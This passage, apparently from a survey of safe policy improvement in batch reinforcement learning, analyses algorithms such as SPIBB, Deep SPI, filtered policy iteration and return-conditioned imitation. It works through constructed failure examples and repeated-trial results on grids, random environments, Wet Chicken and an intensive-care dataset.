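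In the best-fitting model, removing the second fan gains 0.1 − 0.029 = 0.071 on each hot step, but in reality it loses 0.1. A long log makes this worse, since it eliminates every model with a failure rate far from 2.9%. Removing the fan is then a gain even in the worst remaining model, so ARMOR removes it. A larger α would offer some protection by including models with higher failure rates, but no theorem establishes how large it would have to be.

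### Bounding improvement by the error of a learned model

One can also accept that the model is wrong, measure its error and subtract the loss this error could cause from the predicted improvement. SPIBB's theorem has this form for environments with few states. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) proves a version for large ones. Its algorithm is not a batch method, because it learns online, collecting fresh data from the environment with the new policy after each update. However, an appendix gives a version of the theorem with confidence bounds.

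The algorithm first compresses each observation into a "latent" state with a neural network, and its model predicts rewards and the next latent state. Let L_R be the average error in predicted rewards and L_P the average error in predicted transitions, both over the states that the current policy visits. The new policy may multiply the probability of any action by at most D, where D is below 1/γ. Its true improvement is then at least the improvement in the model minus

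ζ = T × ( L_R / γ + K L_P ) × ( 1 / (1/D − γ) + 1 / (1 − γ) ),

where T is the average episode length and K measures how sharply values can change between nearby latent states.

The limit on D keeps the new policy where the model has data. At γ = 0.95, no action's probability can rise by more than about 5% of its current value, so the engineer's controller could raise its use of one chiller from 2% to at most 2.1% in a single update. Even then, a small model error has a large effect. With D = 1.02, episodes of 100 steps, perfect transitions and an average reward error of 0.001, ζ is about 5.6. Many small updates can add up to a large change, but each needs new data from the latest policy, which a fixed log cannot provide.

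The compression itself creates a second danger. In one of the paper's examples, two states look alike under the current policy, so the network merges them. An untried action gives a reward of +2 in the common state and −2/ε in the other, which occurs with probability ε. At ε = 0.1, taking the action in both states gives an average reward of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 20 = −0.2, although it is the best choice in the common state. The theory shows that states with different values are likely to stay separate when model errors and policy changes are small. In a small maze built on this example, Deep SPI separated the two states and reached a return of about 8. PPO, a standard online algorithm that also limits each policy change, merged them and stayed at about 4.8.

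Delgrange and colleagues argue that classical safe policy improvement does not suit large environments because it needs error bounds, and therefore data, for every state-action pair. Counting visits to each pair becomes impractical even in large finite environments, and copying the baseline on rare pairs does not help when nearly every pair is rare. This objection is fair for SPIBB and its relatives, but it does not apply to the safe policy improvement criterion itself, or to ATAC and A-Crab, whose bounds depend on the size of function classes and not on the number of states.

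On 57 Atari games with added randomness, Deep SPI achieved higher aggregate scores than PPO, and than PPO with the same model losses but without Deep SPI's limit on how those losses change the policy. Its transition errors were also lower. But the experiments used PPO's softer penalty instead of the strict limit on D, and they measured final scores, not how often an update made the policy worse. A variant called DreamSPI trained its policy on trajectories generated by the model, which is closer to what a batch method would have to do. It learned sensible behaviour in several games, but its median score was below those of PPO and the other comparison method.

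## Small constructed environments in which the algorithms return poor policies

A small environment whose true returns are known can show exactly which assumption an algorithm depends on. Jiang and Xie divide the theory's assumptions into those about data coverage and those about expressivity, meaning what the function class can represent. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (Liu, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2020) gives two environments in which algorithms fail because data coverage is poor. *Free from Bellman Completeness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gives one in which the cause of failure is expressivity.

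### How Liu and colleagues measured success

In both of Liu and colleagues' environments, every episode starts in the same state. An episode always lasts two steps in the first environment and ten in the second. The optimal policy leads to a particular target state, and the log covers that policy. For each log size, Liu and colleagues ran every algorithm 100 times and counted how often it found the optimal policy. A success rate near 50% therefore has a standard error of about five percentage points.

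This measure differs from the safe policy improvement criterion because it counts a policy that beats the baseline without being optimal as a failure. The success rates therefore do not show how often an algorithm fell below the baseline.

### A rare transition

The first environment contains a rare transition. SPIBB copies the baseline wherever data are scarce, but Liu and colleagues assume that the baseline's probabilities are unknown, as with doctors' decisions in a medical record, so SPIBB must estimate them from the log. In small logs, the rare transition is usually missing and does no harm. As the log grows, the transition begins to appear, SPIBB relies on values estimated from very few visits, and its success rate falls. The rate recovers once the log contains enough data on even the rare state.

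A two-step version of the cooling plant shows the same effect. Its numbers are illustrative and do not come from Liu and colleagues.

| Situation | Choice | Baseline's probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Standard mode | 0.9 | Reward of 1 |
| Start | Economy mode | 0.1 | Reward of 0.93, then a fault with probability 0.01 |
| Fault | Wait | 0.8 | No reward |
| Fault | Override | 0.2 | Reward of 10 or 0, equally likely |

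Without discounting, economy mode returns at most 0.93 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.98, so standard mode is better. The baseline's return is 0.994.

Suppose a log of 1,000 episodes contains 100 uses of economy mode and one fault, which the operator overrode, receiving 10. SPIBB with a threshold of 10 copies the baseline in the fault state. The estimated baseline always overrides there, because the log contains no other action in that state. The fault therefore seems worth 10, and economy mode 0.93 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.03. SPIBB switches to economy mode and earns 0.98, which is less than the baseline earns.

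With the true probabilities, and counting the unobserved action as 0, the fault would seem to be worth only 0.2 × 10 = 2. Economy mode would then seem to be worth 0.95, so SPIBB would correctly choose standard mode. The next table gives the probability that SPIBB switches to economy mode when exactly a tenth of the logged episodes use it.

| Episodes | With the baseline estimated | With the baseline known |
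|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 2,000 | 1.7% | below 0.1% |
| 10,000 | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |

With 100 episodes, the log rarely contains a lucky override. With 1,000, one lucky override is enough to make SPIBB return a poor policy. With 2,000, SPIBB needs two to make the same error, because each adds only 10/200 = 0.05 to the estimate for economy mode.

### A combination lock

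The second environment is a combination lock with deterministic transitions, in which an episode goes deeper only if the policy keeps making particular choices. Two algorithms that avoid rare actions return poor policies in it. BCQL (batch-constrained Q-learning) uses the value of an action in the next state only if the behaviour policy takes that action there with more than a threshold probability. BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction) reduces to the same rule when there are few states.

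Both check how common an action is in a given state, but not how common the state is. Suppose every decision has two equally likely actions. Each action passes any threshold below 0.5, but a given sequence of ten actions occurs in 1 of 1,024 episodes. For the policy that follows this sequence, the coverage ratio is 2 for each action considered separately, but 1,024 by the last step.

In an example lock environment, the agent first chooses whether to stop for a reward of 0.5 or continue. Stopping at any of the next eight decisions earns nothing. At the tenth decision, both actions give a reward of 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. The best policy stops immediately and earns 0.5. Continuing to the end earns 0.2 on average, and the behaviour policy averages about 0.25.

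About two of every 1,000 logged episodes reach the tenth decision. If an action there was tried once and gave a reward of 1, BCQL estimates its value as 1 and passes that value back unchanged through nine steps. The learned policy then continues to the end and performs worse than the behaviour policy. This kind of error occurs in about 4% of logs with 100 episodes, 17% with 1,000 and 3% with 10,000.

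SPIBB with a known baseline usually avoids this failure. With 1,000 episodes and a threshold of 10, it typically copies the baseline from the seventh decision onwards. The baseline continues only half the time at each of the seventh, eighth and ninth decisions, so a lucky final reward of 1 adds at most 1/8 to the estimated value at the seventh decision, well below the 0.5 for stopping.

### Filtering by state and action together

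Liu and colleagues' remedy is to test how often the state and the action occur together. Let μ̂(s, a) be the estimated share of the log that a pair makes up. The filter ζ(s, a) is 1 if μ̂(s, a) is at least a threshold b, and 0 otherwise. The filtered backup is

(T_ζ^π f)(s, a) = E[ r + γ Σ_a′ π(a′ | s′) ζ(s′, a′) f(s′, a′) ].

The algorithm assigns any pair that fails the test a value of 0, the lowest possible value when rewards are non-negative. If rewards could be negative, it would need to assign a lower value.

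One version of the algorithm, pessimistic policy iteration (PPI), alternates between evaluating a policy with this backup and improving it using the filtered values. The other, pessimistic Q iteration (PQI), backs up the highest filtered value. An earlier version of the paper calls them MBS-PI and MBS-QI.

In the experiments, b was 10 divided by the sample size, so a pair passed the filter after ten occurrences. Both algorithms found the optimal policy in both environments. In the cooling example, the same filter gives the fault a value of 0 until one of its actions has occurred ten times, so economy mode has a value of 0.93 and the algorithm chooses standard mode. In the illustrative lock, the filter reduces the error rate to almost zero with 1,000 episodes and to about 0.6% with 10,000.

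The proof for PPI modifies the environment:

1. Every state gets an extra action that ends the episode without further reward. Whenever a policy would take a blocked action, it takes this one instead.
2. The filtered backup is the ordinary backup for the modified policy. The critic therefore estimates what the original policy earns before it first tries a blocked pair.
3. Rewards are non-negative, so this amount is at most the original policy's true return.
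4. Until it stops, the modified policy visits only pairs that pass the filter, so its coverage ratio is at most C = U/b, up to the error in μ̂. Here U is an upper limit on how much of its time any policy can spend on one pair at a given step.

PPI can therefore compete with any policy that mostly stays on well-covered state-action pairs. If a policy spends a share ε_ζ of its discounted time on blocked pairs, the bound on PPI's shortfall relative to that policy grows by V_max ε_ζ / (1 − γ). With V_max = 20 and γ = 0.95, a share of 1% adds 4 to the bound.

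### Completeness under the filter

The theorem still requires a form of completeness, in which the filtered backup of every function in F is close to some function in F. A class that is complete in the ordinary sense can fail this requirement. Suppose each of two states leads back to itself, all rewards are zero, and F contains only functions with the same value in both states. The ordinary backup of the constant 1 is γ in both states, which is in F. If the filter blocks the second state, the backup is γ in the first state and 0 in the second, so it is not in F.

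The filter does not cause this problem in a linear MDP, because the backup is linear in the features for any values of the next states. With few states, F can contain a close approximation to every function, so the condition holds almost exactly.

### The improvement guarantee for discrete states

For a finite number of states, Liu and colleagues derive a safe policy improvement guarantee. It requires b to be no larger than the smallest non-zero frequency of any state-action pair under the behaviour policy. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a term that vanishes with more rounds of evaluation, the policy falls below the behaviour policy by at most

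V_max / (b (1 − γ)³) × ( |S||A| / n + √( |S||A| / n ) ).

With 25 states, 4 actions, V_max = 1 and γ = 0.95, the log at best covers all 100 state-action pairs equally, and b can be 0.01. Reducing the bound to 0.1 then takes about 6 × 10¹⁵ transitions, even ignoring constants. SPIBB's theorem requires about 3.3 × 10⁹ for the same tolerance, constants included. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their bound has a worse dependence on the horizon and say they designed the algorithm for large state spaces.

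With the threshold used in the experiments, b = 10/n, the main term of the bound grows with √n instead of shrinking, because 1/b grows in proportion to n. The experiments show that the filter works in these two environments, but the theorem does not explain why it works at that threshold.

The condition on b is also necessary for safety. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* objects that this kind of pessimism can penalise a well-observed action because it leads to rarely visited states. Suppose the baseline takes action A in 180 of 200 episodes and action B in the other 20. Action A leads to one of 60 equally likely states, each with a single action that gives a reward of 1. Action B gives a reward of 0.5.

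Each of the 60 states occurs about three times, so a filter that requires ten occurrences assigns them all a value of 0. PQI then chooses B and earns 0.5, while the baseline earns 0.95. SPIBB would follow the baseline in those states and correctly value A at 1. The filter is a form of absolute pessimism, which can undervalue the baseline.

Choosing b is therefore a compromise. Liu and colleagues suggest checking how often the new policy's actions pass the filter in the logged states, and lowering b if few do. They also tested PQI on CartPole, a pole-balancing task, with 10,000 states and logs of 10,000 transitions. It performed well at every level of randomness in the behaviour policy, but they picked each algorithm's threshold from a short list by comparing the results, which a batch user could not do. The earlier version of the paper searched more widely and found that lower thresholds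 generally worked better with more random behaviour policies, because these spread the data over more state-action pairs.

### Why the estimated-baseline theorem still holds

SPIBB's original theorem assumes a known baseline, so the rare-transition example does not contradict it. The theorem by Simão and colleagues covers estimated baselines but allows a larger shortfall to account for the estimation error.

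The cooling example has two states with two actions each, and rewards of at most 10. With the two steps of an episode in place of 1/(1 − γ), and δ′ = 0.025, the added term for 1,000 episodes is

2 × 10 × 2 × √( (12 + 14.8) / 2,000 ) = 4.6.

Switching to economy mode lowers performance by between 0.014 and 0.064 relative to the baseline, depending on how often the new policy overrides a fault. The theorem allows a loss at least 70 times as large, so SPIBB can make this mistake on every log without violating it. The log would need about 110 million episodes for the added term to rule out even a loss of 0.014, although the mistake is already very rare at 10,000 episodes.

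### Learning values without completeness

In Zhou and colleagues' example, every state-action pair occurs in the log, so coverage is not a problem, at least in that sense. They compare Q-learning, which repeatedly fits a critic to greedy backups, with return-conditioned supervised learning. Return-conditioned learning trains a policy to predict the logged action from the current state and the total reward the trajectory went on to earn. To use the policy, one sets a high target return and subtracts each reward from it as it arrives. The method is a form of imitation and needs no Bellman backup.

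Their environment, LinearQ, has 3u + 3 states in a row, where u sets the size. There are two actions, 0 and 1, and all transitions are deterministic. The optimal policy takes action 0 in states 0 to u and action 1 afterwards, which leads through every state in order. The other action jumps to the last state or the one before it. Before the authors rescale the rewards, the optimal return is 4u + 2. (The printed reward for action 1 in the second-to-last state is 1, but the paper's formulas for the values require 0.5.)

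The optimal Q-function is 2 × max(0, 2u + 1 − s) for action 0 and max(0, 3u + 1.5 − s) for action 1. A network with one hidden layer of two neurons can represent both, so realizability is easy to satisfy.

For action 0 in states u + 1 to 2u, the reward decreases linearly, except that it is 0.5 lower in odd-numbered states. The jump from an odd-numbered state leads to the second-to-last state, where the policy can still earn 0.5, so this difference between odd- and even-numbered states does not appear in the Q-function.

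Completeness fails because of this zigzag. The zero function belongs to the class, and its backup is the reward function. A network with m hidden neurons is a piecewise linear function of the state with at most m bends, and each bend can account for at most two of the zigzag's u − 2 changes of slope. Completeness therefore requires at least (u − 2)/2 hidden neurons, or 79 for u = 160. The return-conditioned policy needs only 16 hidden neurons for any u.

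### What the LinearQ simulation found

Three quarters of the logged trajectories follow the optimal policy. Each of the rest departs from it once, and these departures are spread evenly over all the states. Zhou and colleagues tested ten values of u from 16 to 160. The imitation policy had 16 hidden neurons, and the Q-network had 16, u/2, u, 2u or 4u. The table gives shortfalls from the optimal return, in the original reward units. The column for the logged trajectories follows from the definitions of the environment and the log.

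| u | Optimal return | Logged trajectories, average | Imitation | Q-learning, most widths | Q-learning, worst width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 66 | 2.0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 | 130 | 4.0 | 0 | 1 | 32.5 |
| 96 | 386 | 12.0 | 0 | 1 | 50.5 |
| 144 | 578 | 18.0 | 0 | 1 | 126 |
| 160 | 642 | 20.0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Q-learning never found the optimal policy. In 47 of the 50 combinations of size and width, it only matched a naive policy that always takes action 0. That policy's shortfall of 1 is still smaller than that of the logged trajectories, so Q-learning improved on the baseline in those cases. In the other three, it fell below the baseline by 28 to 108.

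The simulation is weaker evidence about completeness than the theorem. Widening the network beyond (u − 2)/2 neurons did not help. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives a necessary but not sufficient condition for completeness, but the failure could also have other causes. In state u + 1, for example, the two actions' values differ by only 0.5 out of about 2u, so a small fitting error can reverse their order. Each state's wrong action also appears in only 1 of 12(u + 1) logged trajectories. The three large losses come from the last of 300 training epochs, so unstable training may have contributed.

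Zhou and colleagues also compared return-conditioned imitation with conservative Q-learning (CQL) in a maze where the log contained optimal trajectories. Over five network widths and four random seeds, imitation averaged a return between 90 and 113, and CQL between 12 and 38. The best logged trajectory had a return of 137.9.

### Where return-conditioned imitation fails

Return-conditioned imitation needs examples that achieve the target return. Zhou and colleagues prove that it cannot reliably combine good parts of different trajectories, even when transitions are deterministic and the log includes every action. The shortest example has one state, two steps and two actions, left and right. In environment 1, right gives a reward of 1 at the first step and left gives a reward of 1 at the second. In environment 2, left gives a reward of 1 at both steps. All other choices give no reward.

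| | Logged actions | Remaining return before each action |
|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | left, left | 1, 1 |
| Environment 1 | right, right | 1, 0 |
| Environment 2 | left, right | 1, 0 |
| Environment 2 | right, left | 1, 1 |

The algorithm uses only the individual combinations of state, remaining return and action, which are the same in both environments, so it must return the same policy for both. The best possible return is 2, but no logged trajectory achieved it, so the policy's action for a target return of 2 is arbitrary. If that action is "right", the policy receives no reward at the first step in environment 2, its target remains 2, and it receives no reward at the second step. Every logged trajectory had a return of 1, so this method can also perform worse than the baseline.

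Zhou and colleagues combine trajectories by training a model of the environment and a model of the behaviour policy, then using both to generate new trajectories. They keep the new trajectories whose predicted return exceeds the highest return in the log and train the return-conditioned policy on them. They tested this in a maze where the best route combines parts of two logged routes. The logged returns averaged 40.7, with a maximum of 71.8. The new method averaged 91.5 over four seeds. CQL averaged 34.8, below the average in the log. In a simulated robot task, the new method's success rate fell from 48% to zero when they replaced either model with a simpler one.

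Random transitions are a more basic problem for return-conditioned imitation because a high return may be due to luck. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a gamble gives 2 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. The behaviour policy chooses each action half the time, for an average return of 0.6. Only the gamble can return 2, so a policy conditioned on a return of 2 always gambles and averages 0.2. More data would not change this. Zhou and colleagues restrict their comparison with Q-learning to deterministic environments and leave random ones as an open problem.

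Generating trajectories with a model may make this worse. Keeping only those with very high predicted returns favours trajectories whose returns come from luck or model errors, much as plain batch learning favours actions whose values are overestimated by chance.

### Possible failures and frequent failures

These examples, like the tie among policies under absolute pessimism at β = 0, prove that failures are possible, but small changes to their numbers can make the failures much rarer. In the cooling example, SPIBB with an estimated baseline fails on 9.5% of logs with 1,000 episodes. If economy mode yielded 0.89 instead of 0.93, a single lucky override would no longer be enough to cause a failure, and the rate would drop to 0.5%. These rates apply only to the constructed example. Estimating the rate for real cooling plants would require data on how often faults occur and how much the operators'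 responses to them matter.

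## Repeated trials in simulated environments with few states

Repeated trials measure how often an algorithm fails by training it on many independent logs. They suit the criterion for safe policy improvement, in which the log is random. They are practical mainly in small simulated environments, where planning methods can compute each policy's return exactly.

### Looking at the worst runs

Besides the mean, most of these experiments report the X%-CVaR (conditional value at risk), the mean return over the worst X% of runs. In the chiller example, plain batch learning produces a policy with a return of 14 on 75% of logs and 10 on the rest. Its mean is 13, its 50%-CVaR is 12 and its 1%-CVaR is 10. SPIBB keeps the engineer's controller on every log, so all three figures are 13.92.

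CVaR is stricter than the safe policy improvement criterion. If the 1%-CVaR is no more than ζ below the baseline, then at most 1% of runs fall short by more than ζ. The reverse does not hold. A method that returns a policy worth 14 on 999 of 1,000 logs and a policy worth 0 on the remaining one fails on only 0.1% of them, but its 1%-CVaR is 12.6, well below the baseline.

Estimating CVaR takes many runs. With 100,000 runs, the 1%-CVaR is an average of 1,000 returns, but with 300 runs it is an average of three.

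### SPIBB on a small grid

Laroche and colleagues ran 100,000 repetitions on a 5 × 5 grid. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and earns a reward of 1 when it reaches the top right corner. Each move goes in the chosen direction with probability 0.75, to each side with probability 0.1, and backwards with probability 0.05. With γ = 0.95, the optimal policy returns 0.6 and the baseline 0.4, which correspond to reaching the goal in about 10 and 18 steps. The logs contained between 10 and 10,000 trajectories.

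The experiments compared SPIBB and a variant that can drop rare actions with plain batch learning, high-confidence policy improvement and two methods based on the plausible models. Robust MDP picks the policy with the best worst-case return across those models, which is absolute pessimism. RaMDP (reward-adjusted MDP) subtracts κ/√N(s, a) from each estimated reward, which makes rarely observed actions look worse.

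| Method | Mean return | 1%-CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Plain batch learning | Above the baseline but far from optimal | Very poor, at times even on very large logs |
| High-confidence policy improvement | Slightly better than plain batch learning on large logs | Nearly safe |
| Robust MDP | Worse than plain batch learning | Too low to appear on the plot |
| RaMDP, κ = 0.003 | Among the best two | Below the baseline on small logs |
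| SPIBB | Close behind the best | Safe, except slightly below the baseline with low thresholds and 10 trajectories |
| SPIBB variant | Among the best two | Above the baseline |

Robust MDP often produced a degenerate policy. The logs contain many visits to the centre of the grid, where the agent reliably earns nothing, but few visits to some squares near the goal. The worst-case calculation makes those squares look risky, so the policy keeps the agent in the centre instead of sending it to the goal. RaMDP did the same when κ was 0.004 or above and behaved like plain batch learning when κ was 0.002 or below.

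SPIBB was less sensitive to its threshold. Raising the threshold to 20 made it more cautious, but its return was still close to optimal on large logs. It also performed fairly well on logs from a random policy, which its proof does not cover. On those logs, it was unsafe only when the threshold was at most 10 and the log had at most 20 trajectories.

### Safety tests that never passed

Robust MDP and RaMDP each include a formal safety test that a new policy must pass before it can replace the baseline. In these experiments the new policies always failed the tests, so the complete algorithms would have returned the baseline every time. For Robust MDP, this was true of all logs with fewer than 50,000 trajectories. Laroche and colleagues reported results with the tests switched off, so the poor policies in the table do not contradict any guarantee.

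The settings that worked were also far from those in the theory. On this grid, the theory behind RaMDP requires κ to be about 100, over 30,000 times the value that worked. With κ at 100, the penalty for one step would equal the whole reward for reaching the goal, even after 10,000 visits to a state-action pair.

For high-confidence policy improvement, the researchers chose the approximate version based on Student's t-test because the exact bound was too conservative. The best compromise between return and safety came at δ = 0.9, a confidence level of 10%. They also calculated a bound for each of eleven mixtures of the learned policy and the baseline, then picked the mixture with the highest bound. This reuses the same test data, which would weaken the guarantee even at a small δ.

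### Randomly generated environments

One grid might happen to suit SPIBB, so Laroche and colleagues also generated a new environment for each of 100,000 runs. Each environment had 50 states (25 according to an appendix), four actions, and four possible next states for each action. A parameter η set the quality of the baseline, whose return was η times the optimal return plus (1 − η) times the return of a random policy.

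With a poor baseline (η = 0.1), plain batch learning and RaMDP performed best on average and were also the safest, while SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets. With a strong baseline (η = 0.9), plain batch learning was close behind SPIBB on average, but only SPIBB and its variant were safe as measured by 1%-CVaR.

"Safe" is approximate here. Laroche and colleagues note that losing half the gap between the baseline and the optimum is still a good result, and at η = 0.9 this loss is at most about 0.03. They add that their theorem predicts such losses, but at a threshold of 10 the theorem is compatible with any result.

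Nadjahi and colleagues tested Soft-SPIBB, which replaces the threshold with a budget for changes to the baseline policy, on similar environments. At η = 0.9, it beat SPIBB on both the mean and the 1%-CVaR. Even over the worst 0.1% of runs, it fell slightly below the baseline only at η = 0.9 with fewer than 20 trajectories. They also tested a version that stops after one round of improvement, to which their simpler safety bound applies. It was no safer and improved less on large logs.

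In 250,000 runs at η = 0.9, Simão and colleagues found that SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB had slightly higher mean returns with a baseline estimated from the log than with the true baseline. They suggest that estimation errors sometimes raise the estimated probability of good actions, and that when the errors raise the probability of bad ones, the algorithm can learn to avoid the state. On small logs, however, estimating the baseline lowered SPIBB's 1% quantile, the return that 99% of runs exceed, to about that of the estimated baseline itself. SPIBB needed around 100 trajectories to match the version given the true baseline.

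All these rates are averages over environments, so a failure rate of 1% could mean that the algorithm fails on 1% of logs in every environment or on every log in 1% of environments. The difference matters to someone who operates a single environment, such as one cooling plant.

### A navigation task with a neural network

The same research group also used a simulated helicopter whose continuous state consists of its position and velocity in two dimensions. Nine actions control the thrust. An episode ends with a reward of −1 if the helicopter flies too fast. If it leaves the area, the episode ends with a reward between −1 and 10, depending on how close it is to the target corner. A neural network estimates the Q-function. Since exact states do not recur, a "pseudo-count" replaces the number of visits. Each logged use of the same action adds between 0 and 1 to the pseudo-count, depending on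 how near its state was to the one being counted.

Laroche and colleagues generated 20 logs of each size and trained 15 networks per log. On logs of 10,000 transitions, the standard deep Q-network (DQN) method averaged about −0.5, far below the baseline. SPIBB improved on the baseline's mean at thresholds of 1 or more, and on its 10%-CVaR at 8 or more. But the 300 runs share only 20 logs, so two unlucky logs could account for all of the worst 10%. The choice of log clearly mattered, since DQN averaged 1.7 on a log from a preliminary test.

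Simão and colleagues improved on this design by generating 1,000 logs for each algorithm. The true baseline averages 2.27. In the rows marked "estimated", a neural network learned the baseline's action probabilities from the log. Double-DQN is a refinement of DQN.

| Method | Runs above baseline, 3,000 transitions | Mean | 1% quantile | Runs above baseline, 10,000 transitions | Mean | 1% quantile |
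|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB, true baseline | 92.8% | 2.85 | 1.90 | 99.2% | 3.34 | 2.39 |
| SPIBB, estimated | 58.2% | 2.29 | 1.43 | 97.3% | 2.97 | 2.15 |
| Soft-SPIBB, true baseline | 99.0% | 2.99 | 2.31 | 100% | 3.54 | 2.82 |
| Soft-SPIBB, estimated | 76.0% | 2.48 | 1.71 | 99.6% | 3.30 | 2.47 |
| RaMDP | 0.6% | 0.37 | −0.99 | 87.6% | 3.16 | 0.23 |
| Double-DQN | 0.1% | −0.77 | −1.00 | 7.6% | 0.25 | −1.00 |

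With 3,000 transitions and an estimated baseline, SPIBB had a slightly higher mean than the true baseline, but about 42% of its policies were worse than that baseline, so it clearly fails the criterion with ζ = 0 and δ = 0.05. With 10,000 transitions it passes, because only 2.7% of runs fell below the true baseline. RaMDP had a higher mean than SPIBB with an estimated baseline at 10,000 transitions, but it fell below the true baseline in 12.4% of runs, sometimes by more than 2.

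RaMDP's results also show how much a comparison can depend on tuning. Laroche and colleagues tried values of κ up to 0.1 on this task and found returns far below the baseline. The table reports RaMDP with κ = 1.75 for the smaller logs and κ = 1 for the larger ones.

### Wet Chicken

Scholl and colleagues compared nine algorithms over 10,000 runs on random environments with a strong baseline, and another 10,000 on Wet Chicken, the river task. The boat's position has two coordinates from 0 to 4, with x increasing towards the waterfall and y running across the river. At each step the boat can drift, paddle back one or two squares, or move one square to either side. The current carries it 0.6y squares downstream, and turbulence shifts it by a random amount of up to 3.5 − 0.6y squares upstream or downstream. The resulting position is then rounded to a whole square.

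From the middle square, (2, 2), drifting takes the boat to somewhere between 0.9 and 5.5 before rounding. The boat goes over the waterfall if it reaches 4.5, which happens about 22% of the time. Paddling back two squares avoids the fall but leaves the boat at about 1.2 on average, where rewards are lower. The baseline steers for the middle square and paddles back once there, but takes a random action on 10% of steps. Its return is 29.8, compared with 20.7 for random actions and 43.1 for the optimal policy.

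Apart from plain batch learning, the algorithms form two groups. SPIBB and its relatives restrict how far the policy may move from the baseline, while RaMDP, R-MIN and DUIPI penalise uncertain actions. R-MIN assigns the lowest possible value to state-action pairs with three visits or fewer. DUIPI estimates the standard deviation of each Q-value and subtracts ξ times this from the Q-value.

| | Random environments | Wet Chicken |
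|---|---|---|
| Best mean | Penalties | Penalties, with RaMDP first |
| Best 1%-CVaR on small logs | Restrictions | Restrictions |
| Best 1%-CVaR on large logs | DUIPI | Restrictions |

The ranking changed mainly because DUIPI did worse on Wet Chicken, where its variance estimates were poor. DUIPI also had to be modified before the comparison because the original version sometimes chose actions that never occurred in the log. Plain batch learning was again the least safe, and its 1%-CVaR on Wet Chicken was too low to appear on the plot.

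The restricted algorithms ranked in the same order in both tasks. The best was a version of Soft-SPIBB that counts only increases in an action's probability against the budget and has no safety proof. Ordinary Soft-SPIBB came next, then the repaired version with a valid proof, and finally SPIBB and its variant.

These results come from settings tuned for performance. DUIPI used ξ values of 0.1 and 0.5, which correspond to confidence levels of only 54% and 69%. In a separate test on Wet Chicken, Scholl and colleagues required 99% confidence, and DUIPI then did little more than reproduce the baseline on logs of up to 50,000 transitions. With 500,000 transitions, its 1%-CVaR was 37.7, compared with 33.7 for the better version of the repaired Soft-SPIBB. DUIPI's computed lower bound was 37.2 and held in every run, but the bound relies on a linear approximation, ignores correlations between estimates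 and assumes that Q-values are normally distributed.

### Changing only well-sampled decisions

*Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* proposes Decision Points RL, an algorithm that considers an action in a state only if the log contains at least N∧ examples of it there and their average return is at least the state's average. States with such an action are called decision points. In all other states, the algorithm defers to the baseline that made the logged decisions, so it never has to estimate the baseline's probabilities. The baseline must therefore remain available, which is easy when it is a controller that is still installed or a doctor at the bedside.

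With probability at least 1 − δ, the theorem limits the shortfall to

V_max / (1 − γ) × √( ln(C/δ) / N∧ ),

where C is the number of state-action pairs with at least N∧ visits. States that the log rarely visits do not loosen this bound.

The paper tests Decision Points RL on two small environments designed to make competing methods fail. In one, eight of ten actions are risky, one is optimal, and the behaviour policy usually takes the remaining, mediocre one. SPIBB and conservative Q-learning did not consistently learn a safe policy there. A third test used 500 logs from a 10 × 10 grid. The behaviour policy was optimal except in a few squares, where it chose the worst action 90% of the time. With a threshold of 20, Decision Points RL matched the other methods' mean performance and had a better 5%-CVaR. SPIBB's 5%-CVaR got worse when it had to estimate the baseline. This grid suits Decision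 Points RL because the behaviour policy's mistakes are systematic and concentrated in a few squares.

The medical test used intensive care records of patients with low blood pressure. The algorithm chose among 16 combinations of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, based on 29 features of the patient's condition. It learned from 500 patient trajectories, and the final evaluation used another 1,000. No patient received the recommended treatments, so the researchers used off-policy evaluation, which uses records of the doctors' decisions to estimate how well a different policy would have done. Decision Points RL was the only method with a higher estimate than the doctors' policy, and it deferred to them more than 95% of the time.

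This is weaker evidence than the simulated trials, because nobody knows the true return of either policy. Doctors may also respond to signs that the 29 features do not capture. If they give stronger treatment to patients who look sicker, the records will make that treatment appear less effective than it is. Frequent deferral makes the estimate more credible, because the new policy differs from the doctors' in few decisions. It also gives doctors far fewer recommendations to review.

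### Thresholds in practice and in theory

The next table compares the thresholds used in these trials with those needed for an informative guarantee at δ = 0.05, ignoring any predicted improvement. The SPIBB figures follow from the formula Wienhöft and colleagues give for the original SPIBB theorem. The last row assumes γ = 0.95 and 100 well-sampled pairs.

| Trial | Threshold used | Threshold required | Shortfall then allowed |
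|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB, 5 × 5 grid | 20 | 32.8 million | 0.1, with returns up to 1 |
| SPIBB, random environments | 10 | 55.9 million | 0.1, with returns up to 1 |
| SPIBB, Wet Chicken | 7 | 2.07 million | 8, with returns up to 80 |
| Decision Points RL, 10 × 10 grid | 20 | 304,000 | A tenth of the maximum return |

The largest logs from the 5 × 5 grid contain roughly 180,000 decisions, or an average of 1,800 per state-action pair. At the threshold the theorems require, SPIBB would have returned the baseline in every run, so the theorems cannot explain why the policies in these trials were safe.

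A more likely explanation is that the restrictions themselves keep the policy from exploiting a few lucky observations, even at low thresholds. This would fit the fact that the SPIBB variant and the best version of Soft-SPIBB performed well, though neither has a safety proof. The baselines probably helped too. In the random environments, the researchers built them by adding noise to a policy that favours good actions, so the rare actions were mostly bad. Laroche and colleagues noticed that the variant lost its advantage over SPIBB on the grid when the logs came from a random policy, because it could no longer rely on rare actions being bad.

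The researchers also chose the settings by comparing true returns, which a user with only a log cannot do. SPIBB's thresholds stayed within a narrow range, from 7 to 20 in the environments with few states, but the best κ for RaMDP was much harder to predict. Scholl and colleagues chose 0.05 for the random environments, whereas Nadjahi and colleagues had found that values of 0.0035 or more kept the agent from trying to reach the goal. An operator with a simulator of the cooling plant could choose a threshold by running the same kind of trial, with the real controller as the baseline and logs of realistic length. The result would be only as reliable as the simulator's predictions of what follows the controller's rarest actions, which the log has the least data to check.

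## Benchmarks with continuous control, delays and disturbances

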